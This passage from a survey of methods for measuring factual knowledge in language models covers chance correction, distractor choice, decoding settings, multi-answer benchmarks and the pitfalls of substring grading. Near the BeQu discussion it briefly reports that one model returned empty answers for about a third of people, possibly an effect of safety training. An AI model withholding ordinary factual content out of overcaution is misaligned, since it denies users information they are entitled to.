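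Correcting for chance can't change the order of models that take the same test, because it applies the same increasing function to every score. It matters when comparing tests with different chance rates. *FactoryBench* (2026), which tests models on industrial machines, points out that a score of 0.5 is no better than chance on a format where chance is one half, but is above chance where it is one quarter.

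### Knowing part of the answer

The correction's weak point is its assumption that a model knows either the whole answer or nothing. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the same assumption about human examinees "usually totally implausible". According to *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of marking methods, critics have objected to such corrections since 1920, mainly because students often know enough to rule out some options.

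A language model can do the same. Suppose a model knows only that the author of a book is French, and the candidate set has 25 names, three of them French. If it guesses among those three, it will be right a third of the time. The chance rate is 4%, so the corrected score is (0.333 - 0.04) / 0.96, or about 31%. For a group of such books, a score of 31% would imply that the model knows almost a third of the authors, when it doesn't know any.

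Changing the distractors changes the result again, even though the model's knowledge stays the same:

| Candidates, including the right author | Accuracy | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25 French names | 4% | 0% |
| 3 French names and 22 others | 33% | 31% |
| The right author and one name drawn at random from the other 24 in the row above | 96% | 92% |
| The right author and 24 names that aren't French | 100% | 100% |

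The model scores almost as high on the two-way test as on the list with no other French names, because a random wrong name is rarely French and the model can usually rule it out. A model can therefore score high against one random name while knowing very little about the book.

Varying the number of options also reveals partial knowledge. If models either knew the answer or guessed, the corrected score would stay the same however many distractors the tester added. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports accuracies on the MedQA question set with one to four distractors. The corrected figures below are calculated from those accuracies.

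| Distractors | Llama-3.1 (8B), raw | Llama-3.1 (8B), corrected | Gemma-3 (1B), raw | Gemma-3 (1B), corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 55% | 51.9% | 4% |
| 2 | 68.3% | 52% | 35.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 62.1% | 49% | 29.4% | 6% |
| 4 | 56.8% | 46% | 24.7% | 6% |

The correction reduces Llama's drop from about 20 points to nine. The remaining drop is what we would expect if Llama often rules out some options without knowing the answer. The models seem to have seen the options in the prompt, so the extra options may also have affected them in other ways. Gemma stays close to zero throughout, as a model that mostly guesses would.

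The formula also does not allow for a model that prefers a wrong answer, which can score below chance. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer like writers of 1831 to 1930. Each question has three to seven distractors, so random guessing would get at least 12.5% right on average. Qwen 2.5 7B, scored by likelihood, got 8.6% on the fill-in questions. The right answers are genuine historical passages, while many of the distractors were written by modern language models. Underwood and colleagues attribute the result to style, because the answers are long and a model trained mostly on recent text may assign modern wording a higher probability whatever it says. A model trained on historical text scored 39.5%. With distractors like these, a low score may reflect a model's preference for a certain style more than its grasp of the content.

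### Favourite answers

Chance is also the wrong baseline if some answers are right much more often than others. Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, largely because Wikidata lists many small islands near it. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would score 72% on these questions without knowing where any of the places are. BEAR avoids this problem by balancing its answers.

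The effect extends beyond continents. Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, calculated that always giving a relation's most common answer scores 22.0% on average across LAMA's Wikidata relations. BERT scored 39.6% when ranking a list of candidates.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested how much BERT's accuracy depended on the skew in answers. They built a second dataset with the same 41 relations, but made every answer to a relation equally frequent. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.36% on the original dataset to 16.47% on the balanced one, where BERT kept giving answers that would have suited the original. The five most common correct answers to a relation covered under 8% of the balanced questions on average, but BERT gave one of its five most frequent predictions for 52% of them.

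The fall in accuracy alone doesn't prove that BERT had been guessing, because balancing the answers brings in rarer names, which BERT may know less about. Cao and colleagues strengthened the case by hiding the subject as well as the object, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers to these prompts had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers to the full prompts. They call this "guided guessing", in which the wording of the prompt sets the range of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

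This also casts doubt on some apparently better prompts. For the question of where people worked, BERT scored 11.01% with "x used to work in y" and 40.25% with "x was born in y". The second prompt is about birthplace, but BERT's predictions after it are closer to the dataset's mix of cities. Some people work where they were born, which may account for part of the gain. *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that even across prompts with the same meaning, BERT-large's accuracy on the languages people speak ranged from 3.90% to 65.44%.

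### What a list of the right type gives away

The typed candidate sets of Kassner and colleagues stop a model from answering a question about a birthplace with a year, but they don't stop it from favouring particular answers of the right type. Given the prompt "X was created in" and a list of places, multilingual BERT most often chose Italy in Italian, Germany in German and the Netherlands in Dutch. Using the answer chosen in the most languages raised accuracy from 35.0% (for English alone) to 41.1%, presumably in part because these national preferences cancelled out.

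A typed candidate list also removes the need for the model to identify what type of answer a question requires. Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question, which raised BERT-large's accuracy on LAMA from 30.36% to 36.23%. But among answers of the right type, such as cities, the correct answer moved up for 33% of questions, moved down for 31% and kept its place for 35%. The examples had helped BERT give a city when the question called for one, but not pick the right city. A typed candidate set gives every model the same help with the answer's type.

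Dufter and colleagues showed how much such help can matter by testing fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar contexts. For each fact, they gave the method only the subject, not the relation, and picked the candidate whose numbers were most similar to the subject's. The method therefore couldn't distinguish a question about where someone was born from one about where that person died. It still scored 41.2%, ahead of BERT's 39.6%.

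The task still isn't trivial, since fastText needed a vocabulary of a million tokens to reach this score and scored only 26.9% with BERT's vocabulary. A stored association between Paris and France is also knowledge of a sort. But the result shows that a model can do well on typed candidates by linking two names, without representing how they are related. To test for the relation, the distractors must be just as closely linked to the subject, such as another city where the person lived.

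### Writing better distractors

Many testers now ask a language model to write the wrong answers, and the quality varies, as two examples from *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) show. For Judi Dench's birthplace, York, the wrong answers are London, Manchester and Oxford, and nothing about them gives the answer away. For the animal of the Chinese year 1998, the options are tiger (the correct answer), rabbit, dragon and giraffe. Anyone who knows that the Chinese zodiac has no giraffe can rule it out, which raises the chance of a correct guess from one in four to one in three.

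*Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) keeps the distractors close to the truth by editing true sentences. Its example is about a man who became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and another has him decline the post. Because the versions differ by only a few words, length and style provide little clue to which is true. Each true sentence competes with three false ones. The largest model tested had 66 billion parameters, and no model got more than 58% right on the Wikipedia set, which is 44% after correcting for the 25% chance rate.

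They also tested whether a model that ranks the true sentence above one false sentence tends to generate true text when it writes freely. Two models continued the text from just before the edited detail, and human annotators judged whether the result was true. More than half of the usable continuations didn't address the fact, and the table covers the rest.

| Model | True when the model had ranked the true sentence higher | True when it had ranked the false one higher |
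|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 30.0% | 10.5% |
| OPT-66B | 46.6% | 4.6% |

Ranking the true sentence above a closely matched false one is therefore evidence of knowledge, since both models wrote the truth far more often in those cases. Even then, most of their relevant continuations were false. The ranking test included only one false alternative, but a model writing freely can produce many others.

### Letting the model supply its own distractors

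The hardest distractor for a model is the wrong answer to which it assigns the highest probability. *Factual Knowledge Assessment of Language Models Using Distractors* (Ammar Khodja, Ait Gueni Ssaid and colleagues, 2025) compares this choice with simpler ones. It scores an entity by adding the probabilities of all its names, each followed by an end-of-sentence marker. The marker keeps overlapping names from being counted twice, because the probability of "New York" followed by the marker doesn't include the probability of "New York City".

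They then compare the right answer with n distractors in two ways:

Min@n = 1 if the right answer beats all n distractors, and 0 otherwise

Avg@n = the share of the n distractors that the right answer beats

If the right answer beats nine distractors out of ten, Min@10 is 0 and Avg@10 is 0.9. A model that scored answers at random would average 1/(n + 1) on Min@n, but one half on Avg@n for any number of distractors. A score of 0.6 is therefore poor on Avg@n but very good on Min@100. When a fact has several prompts, the researchers average the results across them.

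All distractors are Wikidata entities that share a type with the right answer but none of its names. The researchers chose among them in four ways:

- Random distractors can be any entity of the right type.
- Semantic distractors have Wikidata entries that share many features with the right answer's, with more weight on rare features.
- Outdated distractors used to be correct, such as former presidents of the United States. Semantic ones fill the remaining places.
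- Model-chosen distractors come from a search for the names that the tested model finds most probable after the prompt. The search keeps n partial answers in play and allows only names of the right type.

The researchers tested random, semantic and model-chosen distractors on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 1,000 facts. Semantic distractors were clearly harder than random ones, and model-chosen distractors were the hardest. The model ranked a single model-chosen distractor above the right answer about 60% of the time. As the researchers added more of these distractors, up to 100, the share of facts for which the right answer came first levelled off at 35%.

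In principle, that share shouldn't have fallen after the first distractor, because a right answer that outscores the strongest wrong answer also outscores the weaker ones. The drop from about 40% to 35% suggests that a search keeping only a few partial answers sometimes misses the strongest distractor. The final 35% is close to the share of facts for which the model ranks the right answer above every wrong one of the same type. Of all the ranking scores, this one is closest to free generation, except that the model can't give a vague continuation such as "a city of contrasts".

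Adding outdated answers to the candidates made no visible difference at first, because only about 1% of Wikidata's facts have one. On another 1,000 facts chosen because they have outdated answers, adding those answers to the semantic distractors lowered Min@1 by 0.17. A tester who leaves outdated answers, such as former office-holders, off the list will therefore miss a common kind of error.

Some hard distractors may be correct answers. The method treats an answer as wrong if Wikidata doesn't list it, but Wikidata has gaps. A search for the most probable "wrong" answers is more likely than a random draw to pick a correct answer that Wikidata omits. The model is then marked wrong for giving a true statement a higher probability.

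### How well do the scores match human judgement?

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared their measure with human ratings of GPT-2 XL on 210 facts. The ratings came from the study that introduced KaRR, in which one group of people prompted the model until it gave an answer of the right type and a second group marked the answers. Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scores rank all the facts in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

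| Measure | Kendall's tau with human ratings |
|---|---|
| KaRR, as recomputed | 0.104 |
| Right answer among the model's top n tokens | 0.185 |
| Random distractors | 0.225 |
| Outdated and semantic distractors | 0.242 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.262 |
| Model-chosen distractors | 0.282 |
| Language-model grader (GPT-3.5) | 0.293 |

Scores based on harder distractors agreed better with human ratings and needed fewer distractors. Model-chosen distractors came close to their best result with about 15 per fact, while the semantic method needed roughly 110 and random selection roughly 130. But agreement with human ratings was low for all three methods. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.282 means that the measure and the human raters agree on which of two facts the model knows better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

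The sample is too small to show which of the top two measures is better. The researchers split the 210 facts into three parts, tuned each measure on two of them and tested it on the third. Across the three parts, the standard deviation was 0.024 for model-chosen distractors and 0.047 for plain probability. Both are larger than the gap of 0.020 between the two measures. The advantage over random distractors, 0.057, is better supported. The human raters also agreed with each other only moderately, and all the results come from one model from 2019.

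KaRR's last place is even less certain. Its creators reported a correlation of about 0.4 with human ratings, but Ammar Khodja and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce it. They had only about half of the original 410 facts, and their implementation may differ from the original. Until someone finds the cause, both the 0.104 and the original figure are weak evidence of how well KaRR works.

The clearest advantage of the distractor method is that it tolerates badly worded prompts. One of the researchers checked 77 sentences made from templates and found at least a minor error in 45.5% of them, such as "the" before "Japan". The researchers then scored 32 flawed sentences and their corrected versions, and compared the two sets of scores using Kendall's tau. Tau was 0.92 for model-chosen distractors, 0.63 for the probability of the right answer, 0.58 for the language-model grader, and 0.47 for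 ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between the generated text and the reference answer. The distractor scores probably agreed most because a grammatical error lowers the probability of every candidate, so their order barely changes. This doesn't hold if the error suits some candidates better than others. For example, "is located in the" favours the United States over Japan, regardless of where the place is.

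## What a freely generated answer depends on

A ranking test uses a fixed list of answers, while a generation test has the model produce an answer under a set prompt, rule for choosing each token, length limit and number of attempts. Changing any of these four settings can change the answer, even though the model's weights, and any facts stored in them, stay the same.

### Questions, gaps and worked examples

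A tester can turn one fact into many prompts. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) uses six forms of prompt for each fact. For the fact that the Spice Girls made Geri Halliwell famous, these include a direct question, a sentence to complete and a question that follows worked examples. Which form works best depends partly on how the model was trained. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that a model trained on questions and answers is more likely to answer a question with the right name than one trained on web pages, even if it knows the fact no better.

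*Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing* (Shaier, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of wording on 16 masked models, though by ranking answers rather than generating them. BERT-large ranked the right answer first for 30% of LAMA's Wikidata facts with the usual templates, and for 72% with Wikipedia sentences that express the same facts. Only part of that gain can count as better recall, because the Wikipedia sentences often contain extra clues, and BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia, may have seen those sentences in training.

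Worked examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants and how to write it. *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) uses prompts that contain only pairs of subjects and answers that share a relation, with no question. These prompts recover more facts than prompts that name the relation. So a wrong answer to a question without examples may mean only that the prompt didn't make the task clear. But examples can also help a model guess, because they show which answers are common.

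### Greedy decoding and sampling

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable full answer because it picks the most probable token at each step. In the earlier example, it writes San Juan (12%) instead of Lima (20%) because "San" is the more likely first token. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step. If it keeps two, it still has both "San" and "Lima" after the first step, so it can compare the probabilities of the full answers and return Lima.

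Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, T, first sharpens or flattens the probabilities:

p_T(t) = p(t)^(1/T) / Σ p(u)^(1/T)

The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and values near 0 approach greedy decoding. Suppose that 50 other first tokens share the remaining 50% equally in the example. The settings then give these results:

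| Decoding | Lima | San Juan |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 20% | 12% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 30% | 31% |
| Greedy | never | always |
| Beam search, two partial answers | always | never |

Lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes San Juan slightly more common than Lima, because temperature acts on single tokens, not whole answers. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that temperature "does not change what the model knows". If Lima is right, a wrong answer from greedy decoding is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact, since the model gives Lima more probability than any other answer.

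The number of samples matters too. At temperature 1, ten samples include Lima at least once 89% of the time (1 - 0.8^10), but they also include San Juan at least once 72% of the time. Accepting any correct sample is therefore generous, especially in studies that draw 1,000 answers per question.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) found that higher temperatures lower factual accuracy, by amounts that vary with the model and the type of fact. The effect can be tiny within the usual range of temperatures. In *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning about real and invented facts, OLMo-3-7B answered 69.67% of the questions about real facts correctly at temperature 0 and 69.42% at 0.5.

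Above that range, some models stop answering. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions that call for reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, the scores of six models fell by 17 to 38 points. These models rambled until they hit the length limit or never stated an answer, but their share of wrong answers didn't rise. Discarding the least probable tokens before each draw recovered most of the loss, so the models still had the ability to answer the questions.

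Testers can't always set the temperature, and when they can't, a single answer is one random draw. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 205 models, 33 of which offer no temperature control, including the GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

### Length limits and requests to be brief

Even at temperature 0.7, two of La Rosa's models, OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5, reached the 1,024-token limit on 47% and 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions. The text cut off at that temperature was mostly coherent reasoning that hadn't reached a conclusion. A tester who marks it wrong is measuring how verbose the model is. A generous limit can inflate scores, because a long answer is more likely to mention the right name somewhere.

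Models differ in how much they shorten their answers when asked to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, and small models' answers by only 15%. Brevity can also reduce accuracy. *Phare* (2025) reports that most models gave more false information when told to be concise. Language models had graded the answers, and such graders tend to favour long ones, so the researchers checked 100 verdicts by hand. They found three grading errors among the 50 concise answers and three among the other 50, so grader bias is an unlikely explanation. However, Phare's questions concern misinformation, and the effect on plain questions about names and dates may be smaller. An instruction to give only the answer also removes any benefit from thinking first, though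 *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that a "think step-by-step" cue raised one model's scores by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of factual questions.

### True statements that don't answer the question

"The capital of France is a city of contrasts" is fluent and arguably true, but it doesn't name the capital. Ammar Khodja and colleagues call such text an out-of-subject continuation. It is barely evidence that the model doesn't know the capital, because the model didn't name a city. "The capital of France is Lyon" would be much stronger evidence, although a wrong name may have won by a narrow margin, as San Juan did.

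Some continuations give only part of the answer. After "Paris is the capital of", "a European country" conveys more than "a country" and less than "France". Ammar Khodja and colleagues left partial information out of their measure because it is hard to quantify. A tester can at least count non-answers separately from wrong answers, or reword the prompt until the model gives a name.

### The right answer at the wrong level of detail

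If the reference answer is "Paris", a strict marker rejects "France" even when both are true. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, addressed this by giving 12,452 questions an average of 2.9 accepted answers, ordered from most to least specific. For Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

Accepting less specific answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about five points under greedy decoding, because the models nearly always gave specific answers, right or wrong. ChatGPT also gave specific answers when the researchers repeatedly asked it for Mark Bils's date of birth. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958, which agree only on the year, which is correct.

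Yona and colleagues therefore sampled several answers and had a model state what the answers had in common. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, this raised the share of correct but coarse answers from 5% to 20% and cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. But the share of answers that were right at the finest level fell from 45% under greedy decoding to about 37%, and the model declined to answer another 7% of the questions.

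Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, show how much partial knowledge strict grading can miss. They asked models for the birth and death dates of well-known people. When they cut the answers of Ministral 3 3B, a small open model, down to the year, its accuracy rose from 38.36% to 74.53%. So for over a third of the questions, the model had the right year but added a day or month that was wrong or couldn't be confirmed from Wikidata.

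Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues give the example of answering "Russia" for the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Ellinger and Groh allow for this by giving credit according to how far a correct answer narrows the possibilities. For dates, they start from a span of 1,000 years. A correct answer that covers w years earns

G = log(1000 / w) / log(1000 × 365)

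A correct answer earns 1 point if it gives the day, 0.54 if it gives only the year and 0.18 if it gives only the century. A wrong answer loses 1 point, and no answer earns 0. For another small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, reducing the dates to just the century raised accuracy from 13.84% to 87.11%. Its average score rose from -0.74 to 0.03, barely better than the 0 it would get by never answering.

Simply asking a model for the most specific answer it could give reliably raised accuracy on dates by at most seven points in the four models that Ellinger and Groh tested. Combining 20 sampled answers raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 61% to 71% but lowered Ministral's from 38% to 23%, so the model that combines the answers can introduce errors.

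### KAMEL and questions with several right answers

Germany borders nine countries. If a benchmark stores each border as a separate fact and accepts one answer per prompt, a model that completes "Germany shares a border with" with "Poland" passes one item and fails eight. Those eight failures don't measure the model's knowledge, because "Poland" is correct and the model could give only one name.

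Kalo and Fichtel designed KAMEL, the main generation-based successor to LAMA, with this problem in mind. It has 200 test questions for each of 234 Wikidata relations, 46,800 in all. Each question comes with every answer Wikidata lists, up to ten, and with alternative names such as "USA". The answers average nearly five tokens, and some are numbers, such as years of birth. They removed questions that give away the answer, such as which sport the Kenya national rugby league team plays.

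The prompt contains one, five or ten worked examples, which teach the model to separate its answers with semicolons. KAMEL then scores precision (the share of the model's answers that are right), recall (the share of the right answers that it gives) and their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Wikidata lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French as the languages Natalie Portman speaks. A model that answers English, Spanish, French and Italian has a precision of 75%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 67%.

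The best of the five models, OPT-13b, scored 10.92% with one example, 16.32% with five and 17.62% with ten. Its results with ten examples show how much depends on the questions:

| Questions | F1 |
|---|---|
| LAMA, 40 relations | 52.90% |
| KAMEL, the same 40 relations | 23.99% |
| KAMEL, all 234 relations | 17.62% |
| KAMEL, all 234, without alternative names | 16.08% |

The procedure was the same on both benchmarks, so the drop from 52.90% to 23.99% comes from the different facts they test. LAMA keeps only facts whose answers are single common tokens, whereas KAMEL draws facts at random from Wikipedia, including many about obscure people and villages.

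Even 17.62% overstates what OPT-13b knows, since always giving the most common answer in the training examples scores 9.7%. The model scored highest on the animal breed relation, at 93%, because most of the animals are racehorses and all of those are Thoroughbreds.

The model scored 0% on years of birth. It always wrote a valid four-digit year but was wrong by 59 years on average, so this looks like real ignorance rather than a misunderstanding of the question. Its F1 of between 1% and 5% on questions with three or more right answers is harder to interpret. The worked examples often had only one answer each, so the prompt may not have made clear that the model should give a list.

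### Ranking first, then choosing where to stop

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, combine ranking with generation. BERT-large supplies its 500 most probable tokens for a gap, and a filter removes those of the wrong type, which leaves about 120. The remaining problem is where to cut the list. The researchers tried five rules on seven relations, and tuned them on other subjects:

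| Rule for keeping answers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number from the top | 54.1% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| All above a set probability | 57.9% | 59.2% | 47.4% |
| From the top, up to a set total probability | 43.8% | 51.1% | 34.4% |
| As many as the model says there are | 27.7% | 59.5% | 35.1% |
| Those the model confirms when asked yes or no | 9.1% | 45.3% | 8.0% |

(The paper's abstract credits the 49.5% to the probability threshold, but its results give that score to the fixed number.)

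The last two rules have the model set its own cut-off, and they work badly. BERT nearly always gave a count above ten, and it leaned towards "yes" for almost any candidate. With the best possible cut-off for each list, F1 would reach 61.3%. Of the right answers, 27.75% never appeared among the candidates, which is better evidence that BERT lacks the knowledge than a single wrong top answer. This evidence still applies only to the prompts used, and BERT could supply only single-token answers.

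### Letting the model choose the facts

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) object that fixed questions test only the facts a benchmark's designers thought to ask about. Their benchmark, BeQu, gives a model the name of a person, place or thing and prompts it to list everything it knows about that subject as fact triples. The full set has 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, and the main experiments use 500 of them.

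For each subject, the researchers collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, and had a language model extract about 110 reference facts. A second model judges precision by checking the tested model's statements against passages from these documents. It judges recall by checking whether the reference facts follow from the model's list. A selection of the 20 models tested shows the trade-off:

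| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 34.9% | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 26.4% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 25.0% | 0.390 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8% | 8.9% | 0.162 |

No model recovered more than 35% of the reference facts, but this is a poor estimate of how much the models know because recall depends heavily on how much they write. Raising Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning effort from low to high increased its recall from 17.2% to 30.6% and reduced its precision from 85.3% to 76.9%. At low effort it returned empty lists for 90 of the 500 subjects, compared with 15 at high effort. Scores also varied widely across successive OpenAI models, mainly because recall changed. On 200 subjects, F1 was 0.165 for GPT-5, 0.417 for GPT-5.1 and 0.234 for GPT-5.2. The company's models are unlikely to have gained and lost that much knowledge within a few releases.

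BeQu therefore provides no way to interpret a missing fact. A direct question about a birthplace at least calls for an answer, but a list may omit the birthplace because of ignorance, brevity or caution. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model less likely to discuss individuals.

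A longer answer isn't proof of knowledge either. When the researchers asked models about 100 things that don't exist, such as the "Valdora Strait", GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The scores also depend on the reference documents and the judge. The 20 web documents contain only about 41% of the information in a set of 200, so recall measures coverage of a sample. In a check of 200 verdicts, the judge agreed with humans 80% of the time. It can reject a true statement if the retrieved passages don't confirm it. One model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata. The passages mentioned only Kolkata, so the more specific answer lowered the model's precision.

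## Judging free answers by substring matching, and the alternatives

A model that answers freely can write the right name in many forms and put it anywhere in a sentence. Most benchmarks produce too many answers for people to read, so the tester needs a rule for marking them. Substring matching, which takes the least effort of the widely used rules, gives credit if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text. It sometimes marks a wrong answer right (false credit) or a right answer wrong (missed credit). Both errors change the measured accuracy of free generation, so part of any gap between ranking and generation may come from the marking.

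### The matching rules

A substring-matching program first normalises the model's answer, typically by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It then loads the reference answer with its aliases and normalises those in the same way. Finally it checks whether any of the accepted names occurs inside the answer. For a normalised answer g and a set R of normalised names,

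mark = 1 if some name r in R is a substring of g, and 0 otherwise

*Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025), a study of tampered prompts, gives the usual reason for substring matching. A model may write "Beijing, China" when the reference is "Beijing", and requiring an exact match would reject this correct answer.

Exact match is that stricter rule. It gives credit only if the whole answer equals an accepted name after normalisation.

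Token overlap gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. Its F1 score combines precision and recall as KAMEL's does, but counts matching words instead of whole answers.

Two-way matching extends substring matching by also accepting an answer that occurs inside the reference, such as "New York" when the reference is "New York City".

| Reference | Model's answer | Truth | Exact match | Word F1 | Substring | Two-way |
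|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Beijing, China | right | no | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| York | New York | wrong | no | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Paris | not Paris | wrong | no | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| New York City | New York | right | no | 0.80 | no | yes |
| New York | York | wrong | no | 0.67 | no | yes |
| Москва (Moscow) | Москве (Moscow, inflected) | right | no | 0 | no | no |

None of the rules gets every row right. F1 gives "Beijing, China" and "not Paris" the same score, since each adds one word to its reference. It also penalises full sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.33 against "Paris", because four of its five words (not counting "The") aren't in the reference.

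The choice between exact match and F1 can decide whether a model seems to have improved. In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training models to answer factual questions. On a set of questions that require combining facts, an existing method called FSPO raised Qwen3-4B's exact-match score from 12.53% to 16.86%, but its F1 fell from 20.76% to 19.88%. The model gave the complete reference answer more often, but its answers shared slightly fewer words with the references overall.

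Two-way matching needs an exception for blank answers, since an empty string is a substring of every string. Fan and colleagues, who use two-way matching for most of their tests, score blank answers as zero. Very short answers remain a problem, because the answer "a" would match "Paris".

The reverse match makes more sense when the tester can see only one token. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, read the token that a model's intermediate layers favour, to see whether the model has found the English answer before it replies in another language. The token may be only the first piece of a longer word, so they accept it if it occurs inside the answer or the answer occurs inside it. By this rule, the model had the English answer for 33% of the prompts at layer 21 and 52% at layer 26. Some of these matches may be accidental, since a token of one or two letters occurs in many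 words.

Other studies check only the first token that the model generates. This is quick, but it doesn't distinguish New York from New Zealand if both begin with the token "New".

### Wrong answers that earn credit

Some false matches are accidents of spelling. If the program ignores word boundaries, it marks "Nigeria" correct when the reference is "Niger", and "Tirana" correct when the reference is "Iran". Short aliases make this worse. "U.S." becomes "us" once the program removes the full stops, which matches "Russia" and "Australia". The band name "The Who" becomes "who" when the program removes the article, and that word appears in many wrong answers.

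Matching whole words prevents most of these accidental matches, but "York" still matches "New York" because it is a whole word there. Whole-word matching also misses some correct answers that substring matching would catch. For example, a program may delete the apostrophe in "Moscow's", leaving "moscows", which contains "moscow" as a string but not as a word. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so whole-word matching in those languages needs another program to split the text first.

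Other false matches happen because the program ignores what the sentence means. "Many people say Canberra, but the capital of Australia is Sydney" is marked correct because it contains "Canberra", even though the answer it gives is Sydney. A list of guesses can also earn full credit. "London, Manchester, Oxford or York" would be marked correct for Judi Dench's birthplace, which is York, but it hardly shows that the model knows the answer. Marking such lists by substring resembles counting a fact as known if the right answer is among the model's top ten, rather than requiring it to rank first, a change that nearly doubled BERT-large's score on LAMA.

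A model can also earn credit by repeating words from the question. The capital of Luxembourg is Luxembourg, so "The capital of Luxembourg is Strasbourg" contains the reference answer. The simplest remedy is to drop such questions, as *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) did for its test set.

Reasoning models increase the risk because they may mention several candidates before choosing one. Fan and colleagues had their models put the final answer between markers and matched only that part. This works only if the model follows the format. A model that omits the final answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning names the right person.

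### Right answers that earn none

The most common advice for avoiding missed credit is to list more aliases. This helps, since OPT-13b scored lower on KAMEL without them. But no list is complete, and each short alias can match by accident, so adding aliases can reduce missed credit while increasing false credit.

Some correct answers fail substring matching because of their format. If the reference is "22 March 1958", a model that writes "March 22, 1958" fails because the day and month are in a different order. Number words, accents and initials cause similar mismatches.

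In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) read failed answers and wrote down what had gone wrong. The answer to one Russian question about Instagram was Cristiano Ronaldo, but the model wrote his name in Latin letters and the reference was in Cyrillic, so the strings didn't match. In a biomedical example, the model and the reference answered different readings of an ambiguous question. Another answer reached the token limit before it was finished. On the biomedical questions, the annotators' most frequent explanation was that the answer didn't match the reference word for word. Because these examples are selected failures, they illustrate how answers lose credit but not how often.

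In many languages, inflection causes substring matching to reject correct answers. A model asked in Russian where Pushkin was born may reply "в Москве" (in Moscow). The reference answer is the dictionary form, "Москва", which has a different last letter, so neither string contains the other. Semenov and Sennrich avoided this in their ranking test by accepting both forms. A generation test can do the same, but it needs a list of inflected forms for every name, or a program that reduces words to their dictionary forms.

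Multilingual studies still rely on string inclusion. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages, including Russian, Ukrainian, Turkish and Hungarian. They counted an answer as right if the model's full output contained the object's name in the language being tested. Their prompts reduce the risk of marking a correct answer wrong because the name is inflected. Each prompt has three worked examples, and the English version ends with "The answer is:", which invites a bare name instead of a sentence that would change the name's ending.

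Any misses that remain lower measured consistency between languages as well as accuracy. Liu and colleagues measure consistency between two languages by dividing the number of facts a model gets right in both by the number it gets right in at least one. Suppose a model answers exactly the same facts correctly in English and Russian, so its true consistency is 100%. If string matching misses 15% of the right answers in Russian and none in English, measured consistency falls to 85%. If it misses 15% in each language independently, measured consistency falls to 74%.

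### How the two errors change a score

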